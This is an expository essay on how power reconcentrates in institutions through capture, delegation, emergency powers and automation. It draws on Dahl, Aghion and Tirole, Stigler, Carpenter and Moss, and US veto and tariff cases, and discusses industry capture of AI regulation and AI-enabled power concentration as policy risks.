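# How power reconcentrates in institutions through capture, delegation, emergency powers, false decentralisation and automated decisions

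## What it means for power to reconcentrate in an institution

States, companies, unions and clubs often divide power among voters, branches, boards or members so that no small group can run the institution for its own benefit. Reconcentration is the return of effective control to a few people after it was formally divided among many. This can happen without a coup or any change to the written rules. Political scientists, economists and, more recently, artificial intelligence researchers have each described parts of the process, mostly under other names.

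In an invented example, the 600 members of an allotment association vote every spring on the budget, including rents and repairs. The meetings run until midnight, so the members hand the budget to a committee of five, which they elect each year. Then a flood wrecks the water supply. At an emergency meeting, the members let the committee borrow money, sign contracts without a vote and put off the next election until the repairs are finished, which the committee itself decides. Three years later, long after the water is back on, some members want to replace the committee. The rules still let a general meeting dismiss it by simple majority. But calling a meeting takes 200 signatures, only the committee has the address list, and the bank can demand its money back if any of the five steps down. Nobody has broken a rule, but in practice the members can no longer remove the committee.

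### Formal authority and effective control

Power is the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, including against the resistance of others. The wording is close to that of Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, who borrow the idea from the sociologist Max Weber. The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, gave it a form that one can test: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A man on a street corner who "commands" the drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who waves the traffic off its usual route does. Dahl measured the amount of power as a difference between two probabilities:

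M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the probability of the response if A acts, and p₂ is the probability if A does not. In one of his illustrations, the Senate raises taxes with probability 0.4 if the President appeals for it on television and 0.1 if he stays silent, so M is 0.3. Where M is zero, A has no power. If the chance of lower rents at the allotments is one in ten whether the members vote for them or not, the members have no power over rents, even if the rules grant them the final decision.

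Authority is a recognised right to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes de facto authority, where people generally obey because enough of them believe the ruler has a right to rule, from authority in the moral sense, where the ruler really has that right. One can study reconcentration without settling the moral question, because one only needs to know whose right to decide people recognise and who actually decides.

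Someone who hands a decision to another person is a principal, and the person who receives it is an agent. The gardeners are the committee's principal, and the committee becomes a principal itself when it hires a plumber.

Formal control belongs to whoever has the right to decide under the rules, and effective control belongs to whoever actually determines what happens. Dahl illustrates the difference with the president of the XYZ Corporation, who appears to run the company because his top officials comply at once when he announces new policies. Investigation shows that every one of those policies came to him from the head of the sales department. Dahl therefore holds that an exercise of power must come before the response to it, so finding out who runs an organisation requires a record of who proposed what, and when.

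No deceit is necessary for this to happen. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, built a model in which a principal and an agent must choose among projects whose payoffs neither knows at the start. The principal has the right to decide. By spending effort she learns the payoffs with probability E, and the agent learns them with probability e. At least one project would do real damage, so a principal who has learned nothing does not pick at random. She approves whatever an informed agent proposes, because their interests overlap enough for his favourite project to be worth something to her on average. Her expected gain is

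u = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where B is the value to her of her own favourite project, α (above 0 and at most 1) is the fraction of that value she can expect from the agent's favourite, and g(E) is what learning costs her. The agent's choice prevails with probability (1 − E)·e. If the gardeners inform themselves about one budget item in ten, and the committee about nine in ten, the committee gets its way on 81% of items while the members keep the right to overrule it on every one.

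Aghion and Tirole list conditions that raise this figure. One is overload, since a principal with too many matters cannot study each. Urgency has the same effect. Another is spreading the benefit of intervention over many principals, as with the gardeners, where a member who spends a weekend on the accounts does all the work for one six-hundredth of the gain.

None of this is a fault in itself. In the model, an agent who knows that nobody will overrule him has more reason to gather information, and the principal may be better off despite her loss of control. Large groups also need somebody to coordinate them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy starts from the premise that people disagree about how to deal with violence, disorder and other common problems, and that a joint response is difficult without a body entitled to issue directives. Some anarchist philosophers dispute this and hold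 that political authority crowds out better solutions. The gardeners had decent reasons at each step, first to get home before midnight and then to get water.

But Aghion and Tirole's model assumes that the principal can always reverse her subordinate's decision if she wants to. The gardeners can no longer assume this, because the committee, through the address list and the loan, now controls the means by which the members would reverse anything. Effective control of an institution therefore includes the practical ability to settle who decides next, as well as control over individual decisions.

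### Coups, centralisation and market share

A coup is much narrower than the reconcentration of power. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites inside the state to unseat the sitting executive. They count it as a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a cut-off they admit is somewhat arbitrary. When they checked the coups on earlier scholars' lists, they excluded 45 events because nothing illegal had happened and another 52 because the leader was enlarging his own power. One of their examples is Khaled el-Azm, who became premier of Syria in 1962 through a vote of confidence, dissolved parliament and began to rule by decree. He stayed within the constitution, so his moves do not count as a coup. Powell and Thyne have good reasons to be strict, since they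 want to distinguish coups from civil wars, protests and rumours, but under their definition power can gather in one office without a coup being recorded.

Such a table leaves out what Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, calls executive aggrandizement, in which elected leaders use legal channels to weaken the checks on their power one by one while remaining in office. She contrasts this with the self-coup, in which an elected leader suspends the constitution outright. She counts five self-coups in the 1990s, and between 2000 and 2013 only one in a democracy, in Niger.

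Turkey is one of Bermeo's main cases of the slower method. Voters approved about two dozen constitutional changes in a 2010 referendum, and the president gained the power to name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law let the justice minister appoint members of the council that oversees judges, and within six months more than 3,000 sitting judges had lost their posts. In Ecuador, 82% of voters backed the election of a constitutional assembly, which then sent the sitting Congress into permanent recess and took over its legislative work. Each change rested on a vote or on a decree by an elected official. The same law can also break up one concentration of power while building another. Bermeo reports that some of the Turkish measures weakened military and civilian elites whose own democratic credentials were poor, so even critics saw them as partly democratising.

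Ordinary centralisation also differs from reconcentration. Before the flood, the allotments were centralised, with five people making decisions that the 600 members had once made themselves, but the members could replace the five every spring. After the flood, five people still made the same kind of decision, but power had reconcentrated because the members could no longer dismiss them.

Market concentration means that a few firms make most of the sales. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the market for AI chips by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. But chip buyers never had a vote over what Nvidia does, so no control has passed back from many people to a few. *Extreme power concentration*, a LessWrong post, uses the sociologist Michael Mann's division of the sources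 of power into ideological, economic, military and political. People who hold one kind of power can convert it into another, though this is often difficult. A powerful FBI official, for example, may find it hard to become rich or famous. A dominant firm becomes relevant to reconcentration when it uses its money to gain a hold over a regulator or a legislature.

### Why the test is reversibility

A transfer of power is reversible when the people who gave up a decision can take it back by means they have, without unbearable sacrifice, even if the present holders resist. The last condition matters most. If the gardeners can get their elections back only when the committee is willing, they depend on its goodwill and have no power of their own.

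The number of people who decide is a poor measure of how concentrated power is. A single treasurer whom the members can dismiss any month is less of a worry than a council of forty that picks its own successors. Power also differs in its scope, in how many people it affects and in how much it changes the odds that they will act a certain way, and Dahl found no valid way to combine these into one scale. He could get ten students to attend an exam on a Friday afternoon when they would rather have left town, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. He thought the question of who had more power had no answer. Anyone who claims that power is concentrated needs at least to say which decisions the claim covers.

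Even if the gardeners accept the committee by staying when they are free to leave, that does not mean they could replace it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts David Hume's answer to a similar argument about states. Hume said that a man whom others have carried aboard a ship, and who can escape the captain only by jumping into a stormy sea, does not consent to the captain's rule by staying on board. His critics reply that people do bind themselves to avoid something terrible, as soldiers do when they surrender on terms. The critics may be right that the passenger has to obey the captain, but it does not follow that he could replace him.

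Reversibility is an imperfect test. It is harder to observe than the number of people who decide, because a committee that nobody has tried to remove may be popular or may be impossible to remove, and the two can look alike from outside. It is also a poor guide to harm in the meantime, since a leader whom voters can dismiss next year can start a war this year. The number of people who decide, and the range of what they decide, therefore still matter. Reversibility also has a drawback, because on Aghion and Tirole's reasoning a committee will stop gathering information if members overrule it every week.

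Reversibility also comes in degrees. Haiti's elected president, ousted in the 1991 coup, returned to office in 1994, but Haitians depended on a costly six-month international intervention to bring him back. Bermeo judged in 2016 that the newer, more legalistic forms of backsliding are on the whole easier to reverse than the older mix, which included open-ended military coups. If she is right, the fact that power was concentrated legally does not by itself show that the change is irreversible. Judging that requires looking at the courts, the electoral rules and the press in each case.

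### Five routes and four capacities

Power can reconcentrate in several ways, often at once. In capture, a narrow interest lastingly turns an institution's decisions towards its own benefit and away from the public the institution should serve. Delegation transfers decisions from a principal to an agent. It is revocable in principle, but authority is often easier to hand over than to take back. A state of emergency is a declared legal condition that gives the executive extra powers or suspends ordinary limits and rights. It concentrates power when those powers outlast the danger. False decentralisation spreads formal rights widely while a few people keep effective control. Automated authority is power that people exercise over others through software whose outputs take effect as decisions or are treated as decisions by officials. Those affected may find nobody who can explain or change the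 result. In the allotment association, power reconcentrated through delegation and then through emergency powers, and the emergency powers did far more damage because delegation had already put five people in charge of the money.

Four capacities can stop or undo this process. Verification is the ability of people outside the controlling group to find out what it did and whether its account is true. The gardeners, for example, would need to see the loan agreement. Exit is the ability to leave an institution, or stop using it, without severe loss, which is hard for someone who has worked the same plot for twenty years. Objection is the ability to challenge a decision, alone or with others, before someone who must respond. Correction is the ability to reverse a decision, repair its harm, change the rule behind it or remove the person responsible.

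### When reconcentration is a catastrophic risk

Reconcentration counts as a catastrophic risk when it is large in scale and also removes the means of undoing it. If the members of a gardening association never regain control of it, the loss is permanent but has little effect on the wider world. A wartime government may hold enormous power over a whole country and give it up after the next election.

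Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make a similar distinction in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. One extreme outcome they examine is permanent human disempowerment, in which humanity loses both its influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic way to restore it, possibly while people still live in material comfort. In their account, consequential authority passes to arrangements that run through AI, people's meaningful agency erodes, the mechanisms of restoration disappear, and the loss becomes permanent. Each step needs its own evidence. Delegation alone does not amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The analysis is conceptual and does not estimate the probability of the outcome.

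Stead and Hobbs define extreme AI-driven power concentration by three components: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, that actor or group severely disempowers a majority of people, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. This definition is the more useful of the two for reconcentration because it makes explicit that some people still hold power and most do not. It also allows for a small group that has acquired great power but has not (or not yet) used it to shut everyone else out, a case that counting rulers would miss.

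*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers an extreme case, in which almost all global power could end up with a single country, company or even person. The world is far from that today. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that over two billion people live in electoral democracies and that no company earns as much as 1% of world GDP. It adds that seizing one institution, even a powerful government, would still leave someone far from controlling every important decision, because no single institution makes them all today.

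80,000 Hours ranks AI-enabled concentration of power among the most pressing problems in the world. It worries that advanced AI could reduce rulers' need for other people's labour and cooperation, and that rulers would then use the same systems to secure their position. It also concedes that power might stay distributed by default, for instance if competition keeps strong AI models in many hands or if laggards catch up with the leading developer. Nobody has measured how likely these scenarios are, and nobody can observe in advance whether a concentration of power will be permanent. But an observer can check whether voters, courts, rival organisations and the people whose work the rulers depend on could still force a change against the rulers' will.

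## How institutions are captured by the interests they should restrain

A safety regulator should restrain the firms it inspects, and a union's officers should carry out what the members want. In both cases, the people with the most to gain from diverting the institution from its purpose deal with it often, while everyone else rarely thinks about it. That frequent contact helps a narrow interest capture the institution without changing who formally holds authority.

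### Ten million for one firm, four dollars for everyone else

A rule might be worth 10 million dollars a year to one firm and cost 5 million people 4 dollars a year each. Together those people would lose 20 million, twice what the firm gains, and they would probably vote the rule down if asked. But to oppose it, a person has to read the proposal, work out what it does and attend the hearing, all to save at most 4 dollars a year. If a letter to the regulator improves the odds of stopping the rule by one in a thousand, the writer's expected saving is 0.4 cents a year, less than a stamp costs. The firm can spend a million dollars on lobbyists, and if they raise the chance of the rule passing by 30 percentage points, its expected gain is 3 million in the first year alone. The firm and the letter-writer have the same right to comment, but on Dahl's measure of power, the difference an actor makes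 to the probability of an outcome, the firm has 0.3 and the letter-writer 0.001.

If all 5 million people gave a dollar each, they could outspend the firm five to one. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why they usually do not contribute. If the campaign succeeds, even those who gave nothing escape the charge, so each person does best by leaving the work to others. In a small group, one member's share of the gain can be large enough to pay for the whole effort. Olson thought large groups organise mainly when they can compel people to join or offer members something outsiders do not get, such as cheap insurance.

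According to ProMarket (2021), the Chicago economist George Stigler built a theory of regulation on Olson's point. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly to their benefit, though they seldom ask for cash. Import quotas for American oil refiners cost consumers 5 billion dollars a year or more in higher prices, and Stigler estimated that 2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the refiners just as much. But every new refinery would have claimed a share of the cash, whereas quotas protected the existing firms. He therefore hypothesised that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk line to start since the board was created in 1938.

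Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks took short-haul freight from the railways, so he expected tighter limits in states where rail journeys were short, and looser ones where many farmers owned trucks or the roads were good. The limits followed this pattern, and his three variables accounted for about half of the variation between states for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. A legislature that cared only about its highways would also have allowed heavier trucks on better roads, so the link with road quality is weak evidence for the theory. Texas and Louisiana provide stronger evidence, because both allowed a truck a payload of 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

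A later essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the five core weaknesses of Stigler's article. Stigler did qualify his theory, though. For example, he observed that politics changes who gains within an industry. The smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used each day, while the largest received only 3.8%.

### Information, careers and outlook

Lobbying money matters more because regulators often cannot judge a firm's claims for themselves. The firm knows its own costs and faults better than anyone. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled the consequences in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991). In their model, a legislature wants a firm to do a job as cheaply as possible and employs an agency to discover the firm's true costs. The agency sometimes finds proof that the firm is efficient, and it can hide this proof but cannot fabricate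 it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the firm can do the job for 80 million, but the legislature would pay 100 million if it didn't know this. If the agency reports the true cost, the firm loses 20 million, so it would offer the agency up to that much to keep quiet, perhaps by promising later jobs. Auditors paid by the companies they audit are in a similar position. The legislature can outbid the firm by rewarding the agency for reporting. It can also reduce the 20 million at stake by reimbursing the firm's actual costs, but then the firm has less reason to keep them low. Either way, the possibility of capture costs the public money, even if the agency stays honest.

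The promise of later jobs is easier to study than most forms of influence, because American lobbying firms must report their revenue from each client and name the lobbyists who did the work. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) tests whether clients pay former congressional staff who become lobbyists for their expertise or for their connections. It examines what happened when the politician they had once worked for left office, since that removes most of the connection's value without changing the lobbyist's expertise.

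They estimated, for each lobbyist i in each half-year t from 1998 to 2008,

log Rᵢₜ = αᵢ + β·Pᵢₜ + θ·Xᵢₜ + γₜ + εᵢₜ

Here R is the revenue from the lobbyist's contracts and P is the number of the lobbyist's former employers still in Congress. The term α accounts for the lobbyist's fixed traits, such as talent, X accounts for experience, and γ accounts for changes that affect all lobbyists connected to the same party and chamber. The last term is random error. The coefficient β therefore comes from comparing lobbyists who lose a connection with similar lobbyists who keep theirs.

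Lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office, or about 182,000 dollars a year for the median former staffer's practice. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that revenue did not decline before the departure, fell sharply in the first half-year after it, and was still about 20% lower three years later. Lobbyists connected to senators on the Finance Committee lost 36%. Those whose senators sat on neither Finance nor Appropriations, the two big budget committees, had no measurable loss. Across all members of the House of Representatives, the effect of a departure was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

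This is good evidence that clients pay for access to people in power, but only indirect evidence that they get anything for it, since the study did not examine whether any law changed. The study also concerns congressional staff, whereas officials at technical agencies may have more expertise to sell and fewer connections. The finding does suggest how incentives work for staffers still in government. A connection loses its value when the politician leaves, so a staffer who wants to profit from it has reason to move into lobbying early and to avoid offending future clients before then.

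Officials can also come to share an industry's view without expecting a job in it, because they meet its people constantly, share their training and may admire them. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, quote an early description of it. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that had set up the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that such a commission satisfies the public demand for supervision, and that the older it gets, the more it will take "the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter proves only that Olney expected the railways to capture the commission, although scholars have long cited it as evidence that they did.

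### Why a satisfied industry is not proof

Carpenter and Moss reject Stigler's advice to infer a law's real purpose from who gained from it. Almost any rule moves money from some people to others, as the economist Roger Noll noted, so a search for winners will almost always find some. Firms may gain because officials made a mistake, or because a rule that serves the public also happens to suit the firms.

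Once large firms had paid to comply with limits on cotton dust in American workplaces, they stopped asking for changes to the rule. The economist W. Kip Viscusi inferred that they now valued it as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, public support or the difficulty of passing anything through Congress would also explain why the rule survived.

By their standard, a researcher who claims capture must first say what the public interest requires, specifically enough to be proved wrong. The researcher must then show that policy shifted away from the public interest and towards the industry's. Finally, the researcher needs evidence that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

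Hardly any case meets so strict a standard. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* cites a footnote in which Carpenter and Moss offer the Civil Aeronautics Board as the closest candidate and concede that even there the proof is incomplete. They accept that they will miss some real cases because they think people allege capture far too often. Their standard is reasonable for scholars but less suitable for someone designing an agency. Firms rarely leave a record of their intentions, so a lack of proof under such a strict standard is only weak evidence that an agency is independent.

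Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture by asking whether the public would be better off with no regulation. Suppose lobbying waters down a safety rule, reducing its value to society from 50 million a year to 30 million. This is weak capture, and the sensible response is to repair the rule. The rule in the earlier example costs the public 20 million and brings the firm 10 million. If the firm procured it, the capture is strong, and the public would gain from abolishing the rule. In their closing chapter, Moss and Carpenter judge that most regulatory systems, and perhaps all, suffer from weak capture, and suspect that strong capture is far less common.

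Abolishing regulation is a poor cure for capture when abolition is what the industry wanted. Carpenter and Moss call it corrosive capture when firms get regulators to loosen rules or stop enforcing them. They think this has been a more plausible danger in recent decades than the one that worried Stigler, which was rules that keep competitors out.

The distinction between weak and strong capture depends on public welfare, not on who controls the agency. An agency that makes every decision to please the industry still counts as weakly captured if the public is slightly better off than it would be without rules. Such an agency may do worse on the test of reversibility than one that makes expensive mistakes but answers to voters.

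### Capture from within

An institution can also be captured by its own leaders. Robert Michels, a sociologist who had been active in the German Social Democratic Party, argued in *Political Parties* (1911) that this happens to every large organisation, including those founded to fight for equality. He called this the iron law of oligarchy. In his account, thousands of members cannot debate each decision, so they elect officials. The officials become skilled at negotiating, drafting and public speaking, while the members, still working at their trades, do not. The officials also control the party's newspaper, funds and congress agenda. Most members are grateful to them and stay away from meetings. After some years, officials who would have to return to the factory if they lost their posts have a strong motive to keep them, and they come to treat the survival of the organisation and its leadership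 as the goal.

Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman looked for an exception and found one in the International Typographical Union, the North American printers' union. In *Union Democracy* (1956) they described how two organised parties had competed for its top offices for decades, and how members had voted sitting presidents out more than once. They traced this to several conditions:

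- Officers earned little more than skilled printers, so a defeated president could go back to the trade without ruin.
- Printers often worked at night and spent their free time together, in clubs and sports teams that the union's leaders did not run.
- The local branches were older than the national union and kept much of their independence, so an opposition could build a base in one of them.
- Members decided many questions by referendum, and they regarded opposition as a normal part of union life.

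The clubs mattered because they let printers talk politics and find allies without going through the officers. The allotment holders in the earlier example, whose committee has the only address list, have no such way to reach each other. A single union is enough to show that Michels's iron law has exceptions, but not that the conditions for them are common. Lipset, Trow and Coleman were almost as pessimistic as Michels about organisations that lack those conditions.

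States can be captured in the same way. *The Law of Constitutional Capture* (Claus, 2025) describes leaders who rebuild governments from the inside to serve their own interests and find ways to keep governing without real accountability. Turkey's changes to its courts, described earlier, are an example of a leader doing this lawfully. Claus mainly blames having a single chief executive. He argues that law depends on what people expect each other to obey, and that a single leader is uniquely placed to shift those expectations. Judges and legislators may then still have the legal power to block the leader, but officials may no longer expect their decisions to count. He therefore considers formal checks by courts and legislatures insufficient and favours constitutions without a single leader.

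The theory explains why a ruler might keep every court and committee in place. But many countries have had a single chief executive for generations and remained democracies, so other conditions must matter a good deal. Changing the formal office may not be enough, since Jarosław Kaczyński dominated Poland's government for several years after 2015 while formally only a member of parliament and the leader of his party.

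Leaders who want fewer checks may find allies in business. In Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026), the economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato argues that populist governments and large technology firms both gain from weaker regulators and courts, though for different reasons. He gives no data on how often they act together.

### Who shapes the rules for AI

Artificial intelligence has most of the features that make capture likely: a few rich companies, fast change, and technical knowledge that officials lack. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews about AI policy with experts from government, academia and civil society, carried out in early 2024. The researchers contacted nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers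 discuss, came up as a channel of industry influence in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in 10, and the management of information in 9. The researchers had shown the experts a table of possible channels beforehand, so these counts reflect what the experts recognised as relevant and do not measure how much each channel changed policy.

Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. They mainly feared corrosive capture, expecting companies to seek weak rules or none, and pointed to attempts to widen the open-source exemption in the European Union's AI Act. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central government regulator, agrees that technology firms have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. It warns that teachers, lawyers, doctors and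 media companies, whose incomes AI threatens, could also capture the regulator. Carpenter and Moss's standard would be hard to apply here, because the experts named 14 different goals when asked what AI regulation should achieve.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. In one example, Cédric O, formerly France's secretary of state for digital affairs, became an adviser to and shareholder in the AI company Mistral. In another, industry helped write the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the drafters weakened the text at each stage until protections for human rights were optional.

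Birhane and colleagues include disputed readings of copyright and privacy law in their total of 249. Such readings may harm the public without being capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, and the researchers state that they did not try to measure how far capture extends. The history of the code is more useful evidence because it shows the text moving in one direction while companies had access to it. Showing that the companies caused the move would require evidence about who asked for each change and why the drafters agreed.

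American agencies must publish the comments they receive on proposed rules, so researchers can measure this channel of influence. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, and extracted the sources each comment cited. At equal length, comments from universities contained 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses, and those from civil society groups 2.3 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. When businesses did cite their own research, 64% of it had not yet passed peer review. The lower citation rates suggest that companies were not overwhelming officials with technical material through these comments.

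Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. But citations are a narrow measure. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual businesses did, so some firms may leave the formal argument to them. The study also did not trace which comments changed a rule, and a company that can meet officials privately has less need to cite sources in its public comments.

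### The case for listening to industry

Regulators have good reasons to consult the companies they regulate. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation inevitable and desirable, because companies can show officials how their systems work. Officials seem to value this help. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former staff of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who particularly appreciated comments with data and technical recommendations. A regulator who refused all contact with AI developers would write worse rules, with gaps that the developers would be the first to find.

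*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) observes that the companies with the knowledge also have a stake in the answer. In Aghion and Tirole's model, described earlier, the better-informed party gets its way on whatever its nominal superior has not studied, so a regulator with only one source of expertise has handed over part of its authority. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend that governments and civil society develop their own technical expertise, and that the wider field find funding that does not come from AI companies. The comments that Tran and colleagues collected suggest that universities and civil society groups already supply regulators with much of the published research. But these groups cannot supply what only the companies know, such as unpublished results of internal tests.

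## Why delegated authority is hard to take back

Legislatures delegate decisions openly and by vote, usually for good reasons, whereas a captured regulator may never have agreed to give up a decision. Legislatures expect to be able to take these decisions back, but often they cannot. This is the retrieval problem, and in the United States part of it is due to the number of votes needed to take a decision back.

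### Why legislatures delegate

The most obvious reason is that agencies know more than legislatures about what they regulate. Justice Elena Kagan, defending broad delegation in a 2022 case about power plants, wrote that members of Congress "often don't know enough—and know they don't know enough" to regulate sensibly. An agency can hire toxicologists and engineers and keep them for decades. It can also act faster than a legislature. A government that wants to freeze a hostile state's bank deposits may have only hours before the money is moved, while a bill usually takes weeks at best.

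The political scientist Morris Fiorina argued in 1982 that legislators also delegate to avoid blame. They can vote for cleaner air, leave an agency to decide which factories must pay for it, and then side with the factory owners who complain. Legislators sometimes delegate for a better reason, because they do not trust themselves to keep a promise, such as a promise to hold down inflation before an election.

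A legislature's motive for delegating authority affects how much it will want that authority back. If it delegated to draw on experts' knowledge, it has reason to step in when the experts go wrong. But a legislature that wanted to avoid blame may be content to leave the power where it is, and outsiders may mistake its reluctance for inability.

### How control over an agent weakens

A legislature can choose its agent, set the agent's budget, demand reports, let people sue over the agent's decisions, and revoke the agent's authority. In a 1984 article, Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared "police patrols", in which legislators inspect samples of an agency's work themselves, with "fire alarms", in which they wait for the people affected to complain. McCubbins and Schwartz thought legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms, which take them little effort and turn up the cases that voters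 care about. But a firm with millions at stake complains far more readily than scattered consumers do.

These controls weaken over time. Senators question a nominee once, and the official may then serve for years. The legislature judges the agency by reports the agency writes itself, and after a decade the agency's staff know the subject far better than the committee members who read those reports. Aghion and Tirole's model implies that this widening gap in knowledge shifts effective control to the agency even if nobody amends the statute.

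The agent also gains allies. Manufacturers make investments that depend on a tariff, and foreign governments sign agreements to soften it. Those who would lose if the legislature took the power back have reason to lobby against the change. When the agent is a president, many of the legislators who should supervise him belong to his party and want his support at the next election. Courts can hold him to the terms of a statute, but they cannot rewrite a statute that turned out to delegate too much power.

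### Thirty-four senators

Congress delegates by passing a law, which takes a majority of those voting in each chamber and the president's signature. To take the power back it must pass another law, and the president who would lose the power can veto it. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of those voting in both chambers. If every member votes, the numbers are:

| | House of Representatives (435) | Senate (100) |
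|---|---|---|
| Votes to delegate, if the president signs | 218 | 51 |
| Votes to take the power back over a veto | 290 | 67 |
| Votes that keep the power with the president | 146 | 34 |

The president can veto a bill that takes back a delegated power, and just over a third of the votes in either chamber is enough to sustain the veto. A power that 51 senators voted to give away can therefore stay with the president even if 66 senators and all 435 representatives want it back. In practice, the gap between the Senate votes needed to grant a power and to reclaim it is smaller, because most bills need 60 votes to end debate.

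The arithmetic also holds only if the president wants to keep the power, since a successor who disliked it could sign the repeal. *Delegation Running Ratchet*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, assumes that most presidents at most times will be reluctant to give power up. It finds that Congress doesn't have the same problem taking back power it delegated to courts, states or its own budget office, because none of them has a veto. A president could still veto a law that took power back from a court, but he would have less reason to.

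For half a century, Congress delegated powers on condition that both chambers, or sometimes just one, could cancel a particular use of them by simple majority. The president could not veto the cancellation. Congress adopted nearly 300 of these legislative vetoes, according to the Supreme Court in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a case about the heads of agencies. In 1974 an immigration judge suspended the deportation of Jagdish Rai Chadha, a student from Kenya who had overstayed his visa. The next year the House used a legislative veto to cancel the suspension, without a debate or a recorded vote. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Court held that the House had in effect made law, which requires the approval of both chambers and a chance for the president to veto.

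The Court struck down the legislative veto but left the delegation in force, so the delegated power remained without the condition Congress had placed on it. Justice Byron White argued in dissent that Congress would have to either write impossibly detailed laws or give up control. He was right about this consequence, but the veto had its own dangers. It let a handful of members in one chamber decide, without giving a particular man a hearing, that he must leave the country.

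In 2019 both houses of Congress voted to end a national emergency but could not override the president's veto. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 had originally let Congress end an emergency by a resolution without the president's signature, but after *Chadha* Congress amended the act to require one. In early 2019 President Donald Trump asked for $5.7 billion for barriers on the Mexican border, and Congress granted $1.375 billion. He then declared a national emergency, which gave him access to money that Congress had set aside for military construction. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency and the Senate 59 to 41, with twelve senators from Trump's party in the majority. Trump vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of two thirds. A second attempt to end the emergency failed that autumn, and it continued until Joe Biden ended it on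 taking office in 2021.

The votes in March 2019 would have been enough under the act as Congress first wrote it. Blame avoidance cannot explain the outcome, because majorities in both chambers publicly voted against the president and still lost.

### The tariff case of 2026

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 applies when a president declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad. It lets the president respond with certain economic measures, including to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. Presidents had used the act to block assets and prohibit transactions, but never to impose a tariff. In early 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and the trade deficit. He put duties of 25% on most Canadian and Mexican goods and 10% on most Chinese goods, and later at least 10% on imports from all trading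 partners. In April he raised one of the duties on Chinese goods from 34% to 84%, and a day later to 125%, which brought the total on most of them to 145%. Several small businesses and twelve states sued.

On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the act authorises no tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the main opinion. Six justices agreed that a tariff is a tax and that the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress. The act's long list of powers does not include tariffs or duties, and the government could not name any statute in which the power to "regulate" includes a power to tax. If "regulate" included that power in this act, the president could also tax exports, which the Constitution forbids.

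Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, in a part of his opinion that only Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined. The doctrine requires an official who claims a power of great economic or political importance to point to clear authorisation from Congress. Roberts noted that when Congress had delegated tariff powers before, it had set caps and time limits or required investigations first. He wrote that, on the government's reading, Congress could restrain the president only with a veto-proof majority. Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute settled the case without the doctrine. The ruling therefore binds presidents on tariffs under this act, but it leaves open how far the doctrine applies to foreign affairs.

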